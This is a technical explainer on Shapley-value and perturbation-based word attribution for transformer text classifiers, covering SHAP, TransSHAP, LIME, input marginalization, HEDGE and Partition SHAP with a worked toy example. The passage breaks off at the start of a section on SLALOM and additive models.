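# Shapley-value attribution for transformer text classifiers, and its limits in text generation

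## How perturbation and Shapley values explain a classifier

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It makes copies of the input with parts hidden, called perturbations, and records how the output changes. It then divides the change among the parts using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For a film review, SHAP gives each word an attribution score, which measures how far the word moved the model toward or away from a label such as "positive".

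Explanations of this kind can expose faults in a model that are not apparent from its accuracy. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. For one post, the scores showed that the model relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The model had learned a quirk of the dataset, in which "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the "Atheism" class.

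### Classifiers and generators

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks in which each layer updates each token's representation using information from other tokens. This is how "not" can change the effect of "good" in "not good".

A transformer classifier takes a whole text and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually build one. They first train a model such as BERT on a large body of unlabelled text, then add a small output layer and train again on labelled examples. The trained classifier might give "not good film" a probability of 0.2 for "positive" and 0.8 for "negative", and it returns the same two numbers every time.

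A generator takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next, rather than for each label in a list. A program picks a token, often at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a hundred tokens therefore takes a hundred such choices.

### A review as a game

Using the Shapley value requires treating the classifier's input as a game. The players are the parts of the input, here the words. A coalition is the subset of words left in place in one perturbation, and the value function v gives each coalition a number, usually the probability of a label. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) compare this setting to a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. The problem is to decide how much of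 the total profit each employee should get, given the profit for every possible group.

Take the review "not good film", and let v be the probability of "positive". The numbers are invented:

| Words left in place | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| not | 0.4 |
| good | 0.9 |
| film | 0.5 |
| not, good | 0.2 |
| not, film | 0.4 |
| good, film | 0.9 |
| not, good, film | 0.2 |

The Shapley value of a word is its average effect on v when the words are added in every possible order. Three words have six orders. In the order not, good, film, the probability starts at 0.5, drops to 0.4 when "not" arrives, drops to 0.2 when "good" arrives and stays there when "film" arrives. The effects are −0.1, −0.2 and 0. The other orders work the same way:

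| Order of arrival | Effect of "not" | Effect of "good" | Effect of "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, film | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| not, film, good | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| good, not, film | −0.7 | +0.4 | 0 |
| good, film, not | −0.7 | +0.4 | 0 |
| film, not, good | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| film, good, not | −0.7 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Average | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0 |

The three scores sum to −0.3, which is exactly the distance from the empty text (0.5) to the full review (0.2).

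The score of "good" is +0.1, even though adding "good" after "not" lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2. The score is an average over contexts, most of which are not the review that the person wrote. It is positive because "good" raises the probability by 0.4 in the three orders where it is added before "not". Deleting "good" from the full review doubles the probability, so a reader who takes +0.1 to mean "deleting this word would make the review look less positive" has the sign wrong.

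Listing orders becomes tedious beyond a few words, and the standard formula groups them by coalition. Let N be the set of all n parts. The score of part i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The right-hand bracket is the effect of adding i to S. The left-hand bracket is a weight. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain, it is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. With three words the weight is 1/3 when i arrives first, 1/3 when it arrives last, and 1/6 for each of the two coalitions in between. For "good" this gives 0.4/3 − 0.2/6 + 0.4/6 − 0.2/3 = 0.1, as before. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put the idea in words: the value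 measures a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

### The four guarantees

The case for this average over any other rests on four properties.

- Efficiency: the scores account for the whole change, Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition.
- Symmetry: two parts with the same effect get the same score. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
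- Null player: a part that never changes anything gets zero. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Linearity: scores for a combined game are the combined scores, φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w) for any value functions v and w and numbers a and b.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four properties. The proof breaks any game into a constant plus a sum of simple games, each of which adds a fixed amount only when every member of a particular group is present. In the review, "not" alone contributes −0.1 and "good" alone +0.4. These two effects would put "not good" at 0.8, but the classifier returns 0.2, so the pair contributes a further −0.6. No other group contributes anything. Within each simple game, the null player property gives zero to words outside the group, while symmetry and efficiency require an equal split among its members, so "not" and "good" each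 get −0.3 from the pair. By linearity, each word's Shapley value is the sum of its shares, which is −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 for "not" and 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 for "good".

The equal split is fair as the axioms define fairness, but it doesn't show how the network combines the words. A linguist might well assign the whole −0.6 to "not", since that word does the negating. The symmetry axiom requires an equal split because "not" and "good" are interchangeable in the pair's game.

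All four guarantees are also relative to v, which depends on what the model receives when a part is absent, and the axioms don't specify this. Suppose the classifier had returned 0.8 for an empty text instead of 0.5. All three scores would fall by 0.1, and "film" would get −0.1 even though it makes no difference next to any other word. Chen and colleagues give an example with tabular data, in which a model uses a person's gender and absent features take the value zero. For the same model and person, "male" gets a score of zero if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1.

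*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, proposed using an average instead of a fixed blank. It defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the parts in S, so the empty coalition gets the model's average prediction. Such expectations are hard to estimate, and in practice Lundberg and Lee often drew replacement values as if the parts were independent. For text, the options include deleting a word or replacing it with a mask token, and BERT complicates both. Sarpong and Commey regard the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, and the arithmetic above supports their view.

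### Estimating the scores

Exact computation needs v for every coalition. Each part is either in or out, so n parts have 2^n coalitions, and each coalition requires at least one call to the model. Three words need 8 calls, and twenty need about a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around twenty. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. For a review of ordinary length, one has to estimate the values.

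Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which parts can be added. For each order, it adds the parts one by one and records how each changes the model's output, then averages each part's effects over all the sampled orders. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used a version that also draws random replacement values for the absent parts. They calculated that, in the worst case, about 65,000 samples per part would bring 99% of the scores within 0.01 of their true values, however many parts there are. Each sample takes two model calls, so a hundred-word review could need 13 million calls. In their experiments, about a thousand samples per part usually gave a reasonably small error, but one model with 279 input features still took more than an hour per explanation on a laptop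 of the time.

If every part is scored along the same sampled orders, the estimates still satisfy efficiency. The effects within one order always add up to v(N) − v(∅), because each step starts where the last one ended. Sampling error affects only how this total divides among the parts.

Pairing each order with its reverse helps further. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that a single order and its reverse give the exact scores when parts interact at most in pairs. The invented review meets this condition. The order not, good, film gives those words −0.1, −0.2 and 0, the reverse gives them −0.7, +0.4 and 0, and the averages are the exact scores of −0.4, +0.1 and 0. A real classifier will rarely meet the condition, since a clause like "not as good as I had hoped" involves interactions among more than two words.

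Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, reaches the same values by linear regression. Each coalition becomes a row of ones and zeros that marks which parts are present, with v(S) as the number to predict. The procedure then fits an additive model,

g(S) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, summed over the parts i in S,

by least squares, with the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

on each coalition, where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit has to match both exactly, which secures efficiency. In between, very small and very large coalitions count most. With ten parts, a coalition of one or nine weighs 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression over all coalitions returns exactly the Shapley values. In practice one samples coalitions, and every model call then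 informs all n scores at once.

Kernel SHAP, run on all eight coalitions of the review's words, again gives scores of −0.4, +0.1 and 0. The fitted model only adds these scores to a starting value of 0.5, so it cannot reproduce the interaction between two of the words. For the one-word text "good", it predicts 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, while the classifier returns 0.9.

Which estimator is better depends on whether errors are compared per sample or per evaluation of v. In a ten-part synthetic game, Mayer and Wüthrich got smaller errors per sample from paired orders than from the paired coalitions used in Kernel SHAP. But a pair of orders needed about twenty evaluations in that game, while a pair of coalitions needed two, and Kernel SHAP did better per evaluation. Model calls account for nearly all the computation with a transformer, so the comparison per evaluation seems the relevant one, although a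 single synthetic game is weak evidence for text.

### Leave-one-out and LIME

Other explanation methods also hide parts of the input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes 26 methods by how they remove parts, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarize each part's influence. Leave-one-out and LIME can match SHAP on the first two and still give different scores, because they summarize influence differently.

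Leave-one-out removes one part at a time from the full input, so the score of i is v(N) − v(N without i). It needs only n + 1 model calls. On the review it gives "not" −0.7, "good" −0.2 and "film" 0. These sum to −0.9, three times the change to be explained. However, the negative score for "good" is correct in a narrower sense, as the effect of that word in the review as written.

Leave-one-out breaks down when inputs are redundant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if either value is 1. Hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so both values score zero. Their Shapley calculation also considers the case where both are hidden. The chance of a true result is then 3/4, and the two values split the remaining 1/4 equally, so each gets 1/8. Leave-one-out could similarly credit neither word in a review that calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful".

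LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, can remove several words at once. It samples copies of the text with random words removed, gets the classifier's probability for each, and fits a linear model that uses a limited number of words. The fit weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, so closer copies count for more. Kernel SHAP uses the same form of regression, but its weights follow from the Shapley properties, while LIME's are chosen by judgement.

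That judgement affects the review's scores. If we fit the linear model to all eight coalitions, with no word limit and with each deleted word halving a copy's weight, "not" now scores −0.5, and "good" and "film" score zero. The fitted model predicts about 0.27 for the full review, but the classifier returns 0.2, so the scores no longer add up to the output. As the neighbourhood narrows further, the scores approach those of leave-one-out, and "good" turns negative. Each result is correctly calculated for its own weighting of the contexts, and the sign of "good" depends on that weighting.

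Shapley published the value in 1953, for games among people, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to individual predictions of arbitrary classifiers in 2010. LIME, published in 2016, used no game theory. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee connected the two approaches by showing that LIME and five other methods all use an additive model of the form g. They also showed that only Shapley values give such a model three properties: its scores add up to the output, parts missing from the original input get zero, and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every context. In *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022) reviewed 41 methods in this family and warned that scoring single words is an oversimplification for text, since a word's contribution depends so heavily on its context.

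### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP partly with a study of human intuition. In one task, people divided the credit for a "sickness score" that was 5 when a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. Their answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the rival methods. This is evidence that Shapley values match common ideas of fair credit in small games whose rules the participants already knew, but the study did not test how well the scores describe a transformer.

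Faithfulness is how well attribution scores match what the model does when the input changes. Ribeiro and colleagues asked for local faithfulness, meaning near the input being explained, since an explanation can rarely be faithful to a whole model without being the model. The Shapley axioms guarantee a consistent division of v(N) − v(∅), but they do not guarantee faithfulness. The scores can still poorly predict the effect of a particular edit, as the example of "good" showed.

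The deletion test, a common check, removes the highest-scored parts first and measures how fast the output score falls. Lundberg and Lee ran an early, similar test on images of handwritten digits, masking the 20% of pixels that each method picked as most likely to turn an 8 into a 3. Across 20 random images, the methods closer to exact Shapley values moved the model's output further from 8 toward 3.

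For the review, the natural label to test is "negative", to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.8. The scores for "negative" are those for "positive" with the signs reversed: +0.4 for "not", 0 for "film" and −0.1 for "good". Deleting the words in that order lowers the probability to 0.1, leaves it at 0.1, and then raises it to 0.5 when the text is empty. Over the three steps, the average drop from the starting probability is 0.57, and no other order gives a larger one. Leave-one-out ranks "good" above "film", which gives an average drop of 0.43. Shapley scores do badly if the test tracks "positive" instead, because "good" is deleted first and the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4. A deletion result therefore means little unless the reader knows which label's probability was tracked.

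The average drop is also hard to interpret without knowing its possible range. The worst order on this review has an average drop of 0.17, so every method scores between 0.17 and 0.57, and another classifier would have different limits. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) makes this point about the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a standard summary of such drops. It uses toy models to show that the limits depend on the model's inner workings. A higher AOPC on one classifier than on another therefore doesn't necessarily mean more faithful explanations, and it is safer to compare attribution methods on a single model.

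A text with half its words missing is unlike anything in ordinary training data, and no normalization fixes this. Zhao and colleagues report that models can stay highly confident on such texts even when the remaining words make no sense. A drop in the score may reflect the loss of an important word or just the strangeness of the remaining text. SHAP and the deletion test both depend on the model's response to damaged text, so agreement between them is weaker support for an attribution than it looks.

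### What the method presupposes

Chen and colleagues point out that machine-learning models are not coalitional games by default. Someone has to define the game, and the Shapley formula works only if the set of players is fixed. The word "good" has to be the same player in every coalition, and no new players can be added. A classifier easily meets this condition because the whole review exists before the model runs.

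The formula also needs one number per coalition, because it subtracts v(S) from v(S ∪ {i}). For a classifier, that number is the probability of a label. A generator returns text, which can't be subtracted, so the formula requires a scalarizer, a rule that turns generated text or its probability into a number. The set of parts also grows during generation, because each token the generator writes becomes part of the input for the next.

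## TransSHAP: explaining a BERT sentiment classifier by hiding words

The usual implementation of Kernel SHAP takes a table of numbers, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. BERT takes text, and its tokenizer splits rarer words into several tokens, so "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". To compute Shapley values for a BERT classifier with Kernel SHAP, one has to convert each sentence into a row of numbers that Kernel SHAP can perturb, then convert the perturbed rows back into text. *BERT meets Shapley* (Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues, 2021) introduced TransSHAP to do this.

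### From a tweet to a row of numbers and back

Kokalj and colleagues demonstrated TransSHAP on tweets, including "I hate when people put lol when we are having a serious talk". The method processes this tweet in five steps.

1. It splits the tweet into words, emojis, exclamation marks and question marks, and discards other punctuation.
2. It gives every distinct word a number, so the tweet becomes a row of 13 numbers. "When" occurs twice, and its number appears in two columns.
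3. Kernel SHAP makes changed copies of the row. In each copy some columns keep their numbers, and the rest get numbers that stand for other words.
4. TransSHAP turns each copy back into words, and BERT's tokenizer cuts these into tokens.
5. BERT classifies every copy. Its probabilities go back to Kernel SHAP, which fits its regression and returns a score for each column, and so for each word.

The word numbers are arbitrary, but they don't affect the result because the regression uses only whether each column kept its original value. For this tweet, "hate" contributed strongly to the label "negative", and "lol" counted slightly against it.

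TransSHAP perturbs the text before BERT's tokenizer splits it, so the players are whole words. This choice affects the scores. In the invented review "not good film", the words "not" and "good" together contribute −0.6 beyond their separate effects, and each gets half of that. Suppose instead that the tokenizer split "good" into two pieces, that the pieces were the players, and that neither had any effect without the other. Then "not" and the two pieces would share the −0.6 equally. The score for "not" would change from −0.4 to −0.3, and the total for "good" would change from +0.1 to 0, even though the classifier and the review were the same.

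### What the survey tested

The demonstration used CroSloEngual BERT, a model for Croatian, Slovenian and English. Kokalj and colleagues trained it further on a dataset of 87,428 English tweets that people had labelled positive, negative or neutral, and it reached an accuracy of 66.6%. About a third of the explanations would therefore be for a wrong label. They can still be accurate, because the scores describe what influenced the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

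In a survey, researchers and doctoral students saw three pictures explaining the same example, drawn by LIME, the SHAP library and TransSHAP. The TransSHAP picture has a vertical bar for each word, in sentence order. The survey received 38 complete responses.

| | TransSHAP | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, average score from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.13 | 2.42 |
| Would use it | 42.1% | 44.7% | 34.2% |
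| Votes in the overall ranking | 40.0% | 54.3% | 5.7% |

TransSHAP had the best layout, but LIME ranked first overall. The number of people willing to use each method differed by one out of 38.

The survey respondents judged visualizations. The SHAP and TransSHAP visualizations both displayed scores from Kernel SHAP, so the gap between 2.42 and 3.66 comes from how the scores were drawn. Kokalj and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so their results don't show whether "hate" mattered to the classifier as much as its bar suggests.

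### Ways of hiding a word

Kokalj and colleagues themselves raise a reason to doubt TransSHAP's attributions. The method replaces hidden words with random ones, which can make the text ungrammatical or unintelligible. A random word can also add a sentiment of its own. If "awful" replaces "people", the output changes for reasons that have little to do with the loss of "people".

Several other ways of hiding a word are available:

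- Deletion closes the gap, so the text gets shorter and the remaining words move together.
- A stand-in token keeps the gap open. It may be BERT's mask token, its token for unknown words or the token that pads short texts to a fixed length. A vector of zeros in place of the word's representation works similarly.
- Attention masking leaves the text as it is and stops the other tokens from using information from the hidden one.
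- A language model can fill the gap with words that fit the context.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared these options on BERT and the closely related RoBERTa. They trained ten copies of each model on film-review sentences and ten on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They then hid a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy, assuming that a model is more accurate on inputs that resemble its training data.

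Mask tokens and attention masking reduced accuracy the least. On film reviews, BERT did up to 10.45 points worse with zero vectors than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa did up to 4.72 points worse with deletion than with attention masking. Using a language model to replace words regularly left accuracy more than 10 points below the best option.

Accuracy is a poor measure of naturalness in that last result, where the language model should have produced the most natural text. If the model completes "a ___ film" with "terrible", the new text is ordinary, but the original positive label no longer fits it. The comparison is more convincing for the other methods, since none of them adds new evidence about the label.

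### Replacing a word with BERT's guesses

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, gave the main argument for natural replacements. Their example is the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier labeled positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890. The classifier may have been reacting to the padding token, which doesn't belong in the middle of a sentence, rather than to the loss of the comma.

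Input marginalization replaces the word with many candidates and averages the results. If x₋ᵢ is the text without word i, the probability of label y is

p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(y | w, x₋ᵢ) × p(w | x₋ᵢ), summed over candidate words w.

The first factor is the classifier's probability for the label when w fills the gap. The second is the likelihood of w in that gap, which BERT can estimate because it was originally trained to guess masked words. When the comma is hidden, "a" has a likelihood of 0.009 and gives a label probability of 0.977, while "not" has a likelihood of 0.002 and lowers the label probability to 0.457. The hidden word's score is the difference between the log-odds of the label for the original text and for the likelihood-weighted average, where the odds are p/(1 − p).

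BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens. Kim and colleagues kept only candidate tokens with a likelihood above 0.00001, which left 791 per position on average and hardly changed the scores. A sentence of 20 tokens still needs about 16,000 classifier calls, compared with 21 for leave-one-out.

Input marginalization was tested on film reviews with a variant of the deletion test. The test replaces the highest-scored words with BERT's suggestions, up to 20% of the text, and measures the area under the curve of the label's probability, which is smaller when the probability falls faster. The area was 0.4972 for input marginalization, 0.5284 for scores based on padding tokens and 0.5170 for scores based on the unknown-word token. Input marginalization also gave smaller scores to words that annotators had marked as neutral, averaging 0.053 against 0.175 with padding.

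Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reproduced the result of the deletion test and disputed what it meant. One of their objections follows from the formula. Let π be the likelihood that BERT gives to the original word, f the classifier's output on the original text, and f′ its average output over the other candidates. Then the average over all candidates is πf + (1 − π)f′, and the drop from the original output is

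f − [πf + (1 − π)f′] = (1 − π)(f − f′).

In "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a likelihood of 0.9793, so the classifier's output cannot drop by more than 0.021, however much it depends on that word. The log-odds scale stretches small drops when the output is close to 1, but in Pham and colleagues' examples, easily predicted words still scored near zero, even after the classifier's weights were replaced with random values. BERT predicted the missing word correctly about half the time on film reviews, so the problem is common.

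Pham and colleagues call this a theoretical flaw, but the scores still faithfully measure a narrower quantity, how much a word adds to what its neighbours already imply. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the parts in S, which leads to the same measure. Shapley values reduce the effect because some coalitions also hide "stone", which makes "stepping" much harder to guess.

Natural text can be uninformative in other ways. In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) compared five methods that make small edits to try to change a BERT classifier's label. The methods that used large language models produced natural text but often failed to change the label. Older methods that substitute words using the classifier's internals changed it effectively.

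### Why the deletion test cannot choose between them

Pham and colleagues also object to the test itself. They added plain deletion to the comparison and ran two tests, one that deletes the highest-scored words and one that replaces them with BERT's suggestions. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better, for film reviews and for e-SNLI, a version of the sentence-pair task. The best result in each column is in bold.

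| How the method hides a word | Reviews, test deletes | Reviews, test replaces | Pairs, test deletes | Pairs, test replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | **0.4241** | 0.5065 | **0.2506** | 0.3328 |
| Padding token | 0.4374 | 0.4970 | 0.2798 | 0.3240 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.4464 | 0.5047 | 0.3742 | 0.3636 |
| Input marginalization | 0.4732 | **0.4922** | 0.3912 | **0.2816** |

Input marginalization comes last when the test deletes words and first when the test replaces them. Deletion wins whenever the test deletes.

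This is partly because the first step of the deletion test measures exactly the drop that leave-one-out with deletion uses as a word's score, so no other ranking can beat leave-one-out at that step. A test that replaces words with BERT's suggestions gives input marginalization a similar advantage. Kernel SHAP benefits less because it averages over many coalitions, but a deletion test used to choose between mask tokens and deletion for TransSHAP would have the same bias.

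Pham and colleagues therefore turned to tests that don't have this bias. In one, they removed the highest-scored words from every film review, trained new classifiers on what was left, and measured accuracy. If a method finds the words that indicate the label, the new classifiers should do badly. Removing 10% of the words lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% with deletion scores, to 76.2% with input marginalization, and to 89.2% when the words were chosen at random. At 20% and 30%, the two scoring methods did not differ reliably. Deletion scores also overlapped more with the words that people had highlighted as important. In another test, the classifier's last layer was given random weights, which should change any score that describes the classifier. Deletion scores changed sign 71% of the time, compared with 62% for input marginalization.

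None of these tests cleanly measures faithfulness to the original model. Retraining produces a different classifier, human highlights show which words people would use, and good attribution scores must change when the model's weights are randomized, but bad ones can change too. Still, in all of the tests, natural replacements brought no advantage when a method hid one word at a time. Deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, so natural replacements had little lost accuracy to recover.

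SHAP and LIME hide many words at once, which does more damage than leaving out one. LIME's copies lack about half their words on average, and accuracy on them drops by 16.4 points for film reviews and 25.7 for sentence pairs. When Pham and colleagues filled LIME's gaps with BERT's top predictions, the attribution scores were slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests, though they agreed no better with human highlights. TransSHAP is closer to LIME than to leave-one-out in this respect, so the results give some support to Kokalj and colleagues' plan to choose replacement words with a language model. The evidence is indirect because Pham and colleagues did not test Kernel SHAP.

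### Training the classifier on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues proposed changing the classifier instead of the perturbations. They start with a BERT model that has learned to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain its output for "superb", one replaces the word with the mask token and compares the two outputs. But the model's labelled examples included no lone mask token, so its output for the mask depends largely on accidents of training, such as its random starting weights. The score for "superb" depends on those accidents too, so it isn't a reliable record of what the model learned from data.

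Their remedy, counterfactual training, doubles every training batch by adding a copy of each text with most of its words hidden at random and its label unchanged. The classifier therefore trains on the kind of input that an explanation method will later give it. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but it raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between ways of hiding words.

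Counterfactual training also changed the results of deletion tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, hiding the words that LIME ranked highest lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 52.0 points on average, compared with 36.3 points after counterfactual training. Hase and colleagues also ran a test that keeps only the chosen words and hides the rest. For the sentence pairs, they had a program try random sets of words and keep the best. When shown only those words, ordinary models were 1.5 points more confident than with the full text, while retrained models were 15.4 points less confident.

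Ordinary models probably make erratic predictions on fragments, and a search can exploit this. That is more likely than a few words from a sentence pair containing better evidence than the whole pair. Training on fragments may also explain part of the difference, since it teaches a model to predict from whatever words remain.

Only someone who controls the classifier's training can use counterfactual training, and the explanations then describe the new model. For an existing classifier, Hase and colleagues recommend mask tokens or attention masking. Their comparison did not include TransSHAP's random words.

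### Grouping words in longer texts

A review of several hundred words has too many coalitions to sample well, and single-word scores can miss how words work together in a phrase. Researchers have therefore arranged words in a hierarchy, with the whole text at the top, phrases below it and single words at the bottom.

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, build the hierarchy from the classifier's own behaviour. Their method, HEDGE, starts with the full text and repeatedly cuts a span in two at the point where the two sides interact least. For two spans a and b and a set S of other spans, the interaction is

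v(S ∪ {a, b}) − v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S ∪ {b}) + v(S),

which HEDGE averages over sets S with Shapley-style weights. To save time it considers only neighbouring spans, and it hides words with padding tokens.

For the review "not good film", HEDGE uses the probability of the predicted label, "negative". A cut between "not" and "good film" separates spans with an interaction of 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. A cut between "not good" and "film" gives 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so HEDGE cuts there and keeps "not good" together.

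HEDGE then scores each span by running the classifier on that span alone and subtracting the strongest rival label's probability from the predicted label's. "Not good" gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and "film" gets 0. At the next level of the hierarchy, "not" gets 0.2 and "good" gets −0.8. These scores show that "good" alone points to a positive review and that "not" reverses it, which the single Shapley score for "good" obscured. But the word scores sum to −0.6, while the full review scores +0.6. HEDGE uses Shapley weights to decide where to split the text, but its scores do not have the efficiency property.

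On BERT, deleting the top 20% of words by HEDGE score lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.479 on short film reviews, compared with 0.464 for leave-one-out, 0.462 for Shapley values from sampled orders and 0.411 for Kernel SHAP. On longer reviews from IMDB, the figures were 0.411, 0.335, 0.355 and 0.223, in the same order. HEDGE's advantage is small on short reviews and clearer on longer ones, but all these figures come from a deletion test and share its weaknesses. Chen, Zheng and Ji suspected that leave-one-out did well because its criterion matches the test.

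They also asked nine crowd workers to guess a model's prediction for 100 IMDB reviews from the top-scored word or phrase. For a recurrent network, an older type of model, the guesses matched the prediction 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 56% with Kernel SHAP. For BERT, they matched 75% of the time with HEDGE. A phrase like "not a bad" is easier to interpret than "bad", so showing phrases probably accounts for some of HEDGE's lead over Kernel SHAP.

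HEDGE can only group adjacent words. In "not, as the posters claim, good", it can join "not" and "good" only by including every word between them. *PE* (2024), which introduces a later hierarchical method, notes this limit and adds that a successor to HEDGE avoids it but takes a long time to run.

Partition SHAP, part of the SHAP library, keeps more of the Shapley framework. It needs a tree of groups, which for text the library builds from the string itself, without calling the classifier. According to the library's documentation, the method then divides credit recursively down this tree. The results are Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups.

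The scores still satisfy efficiency, but symmetry holds only between the two branches at each fork. Suppose "not", "very" and "good" change the output by −0.6 when all three are present and have no effect otherwise. Shapley values give each word −0.2. If the tree puts "very good" in one branch and "not" in the other, each branch gets −0.3, so "very" and "good" get −0.15 each. When only two words interact, they share the effect equally wherever the tree places them. When three or more interact, a different tree can give different scores for the same classifier.

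Grouping also handles subword tokens. In the earlier example, where the tokenizer split "good" in two, a branch holding both pieces would get +0.1, the same total as the whole word.

The main advantage of Partition SHAP is that it needs fewer classifier calls. With a balanced tree, the number of calls needed to compute its values exactly grows with the square of the number of tokens. For 100 tokens, that is on the order of 10,000 calls, while exact Shapley values need 2^100, about 10^30. If fewer calls are allowed, the method may stop before it reaches single words. It then assigns credit to whole groups, as SHAP's *Partition explainer* guide explains. This suits text because a run of neighbouring words is a sensible unit. Later researchers also applied Partition SHAP to models that write summaries.

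### Classifier explanations in 2025 and 2026

The SHAP library now does the conversion that Kokalj and colleagues programmed by hand. A user can pass in a transformer's tokenizer, and the library uses it to set up the masking, as shown in SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers*. The text module in the current SHAP documentation replaces hidden tokens with the tokenizer's mask token, or with "…" if there is none, and can replace a run of hidden tokens with a single mask. It makes one masked text per coalition and does not average over possible replacements, so v(S) is the model's output for that text, not the expectation that Lundberg and Lee defined. ferret, a toolkit for explaining transformers, uses Partition SHAP as its default SHAP algorithm.

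TransSHAP is still the standard reference for SHAP on BERT-like models. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, presents it alongside LIME as a way to attribute such a model's output to words. The survey lists two familiar drawbacks of SHAP: users must choose how to remove a word, and exact values take a lot of computation.

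Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, avoid both by never running the model on altered text. They build the value function from attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token. They multiply each weight by its estimated effect on the label's score, set negative effects to zero, and average over the network. In their simplest version, the value of a coalition is the sum of the averaged products for the links between its tokens and the special token BERT uses for classification.

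In that version, each token adds the same amount to every coalition, so its Shapley value is its own product. Efficiency holds, but the scores sum to total weighted attention, not to a change in the label's probability. Eggen and colleagues call this a proxy game, whose scores are faithful to the classifier only as far as the proxy captures the classifier's behaviour.

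## SLALOM: why one score per word does not predict a transformer

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that, apart from trivial cases, a simplified transformer cannot be an additive model, which gives each token a weight and adds the weights up. People often assume an additive model when they read attribution scores as predictions. If a word has a score of +0.3, they expect the output to fall by about 0.3 without it, and if two words are removed, they expect it to fall by the sum of both scores. The paper proposes SLALOM, which describes each token with two scores instead of one.

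### Repeating one word

An additive model of a text with tokens t₁, t₂, … has the form

F(t) = b + Σ wᵢ(tᵢ),

where F is the log-odds of the label "positive", b is a constant, and wᵢ(tᵢ) is the weight of the token at position i. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 in every position, each further "perfect" raises the log-odds by 1.5.

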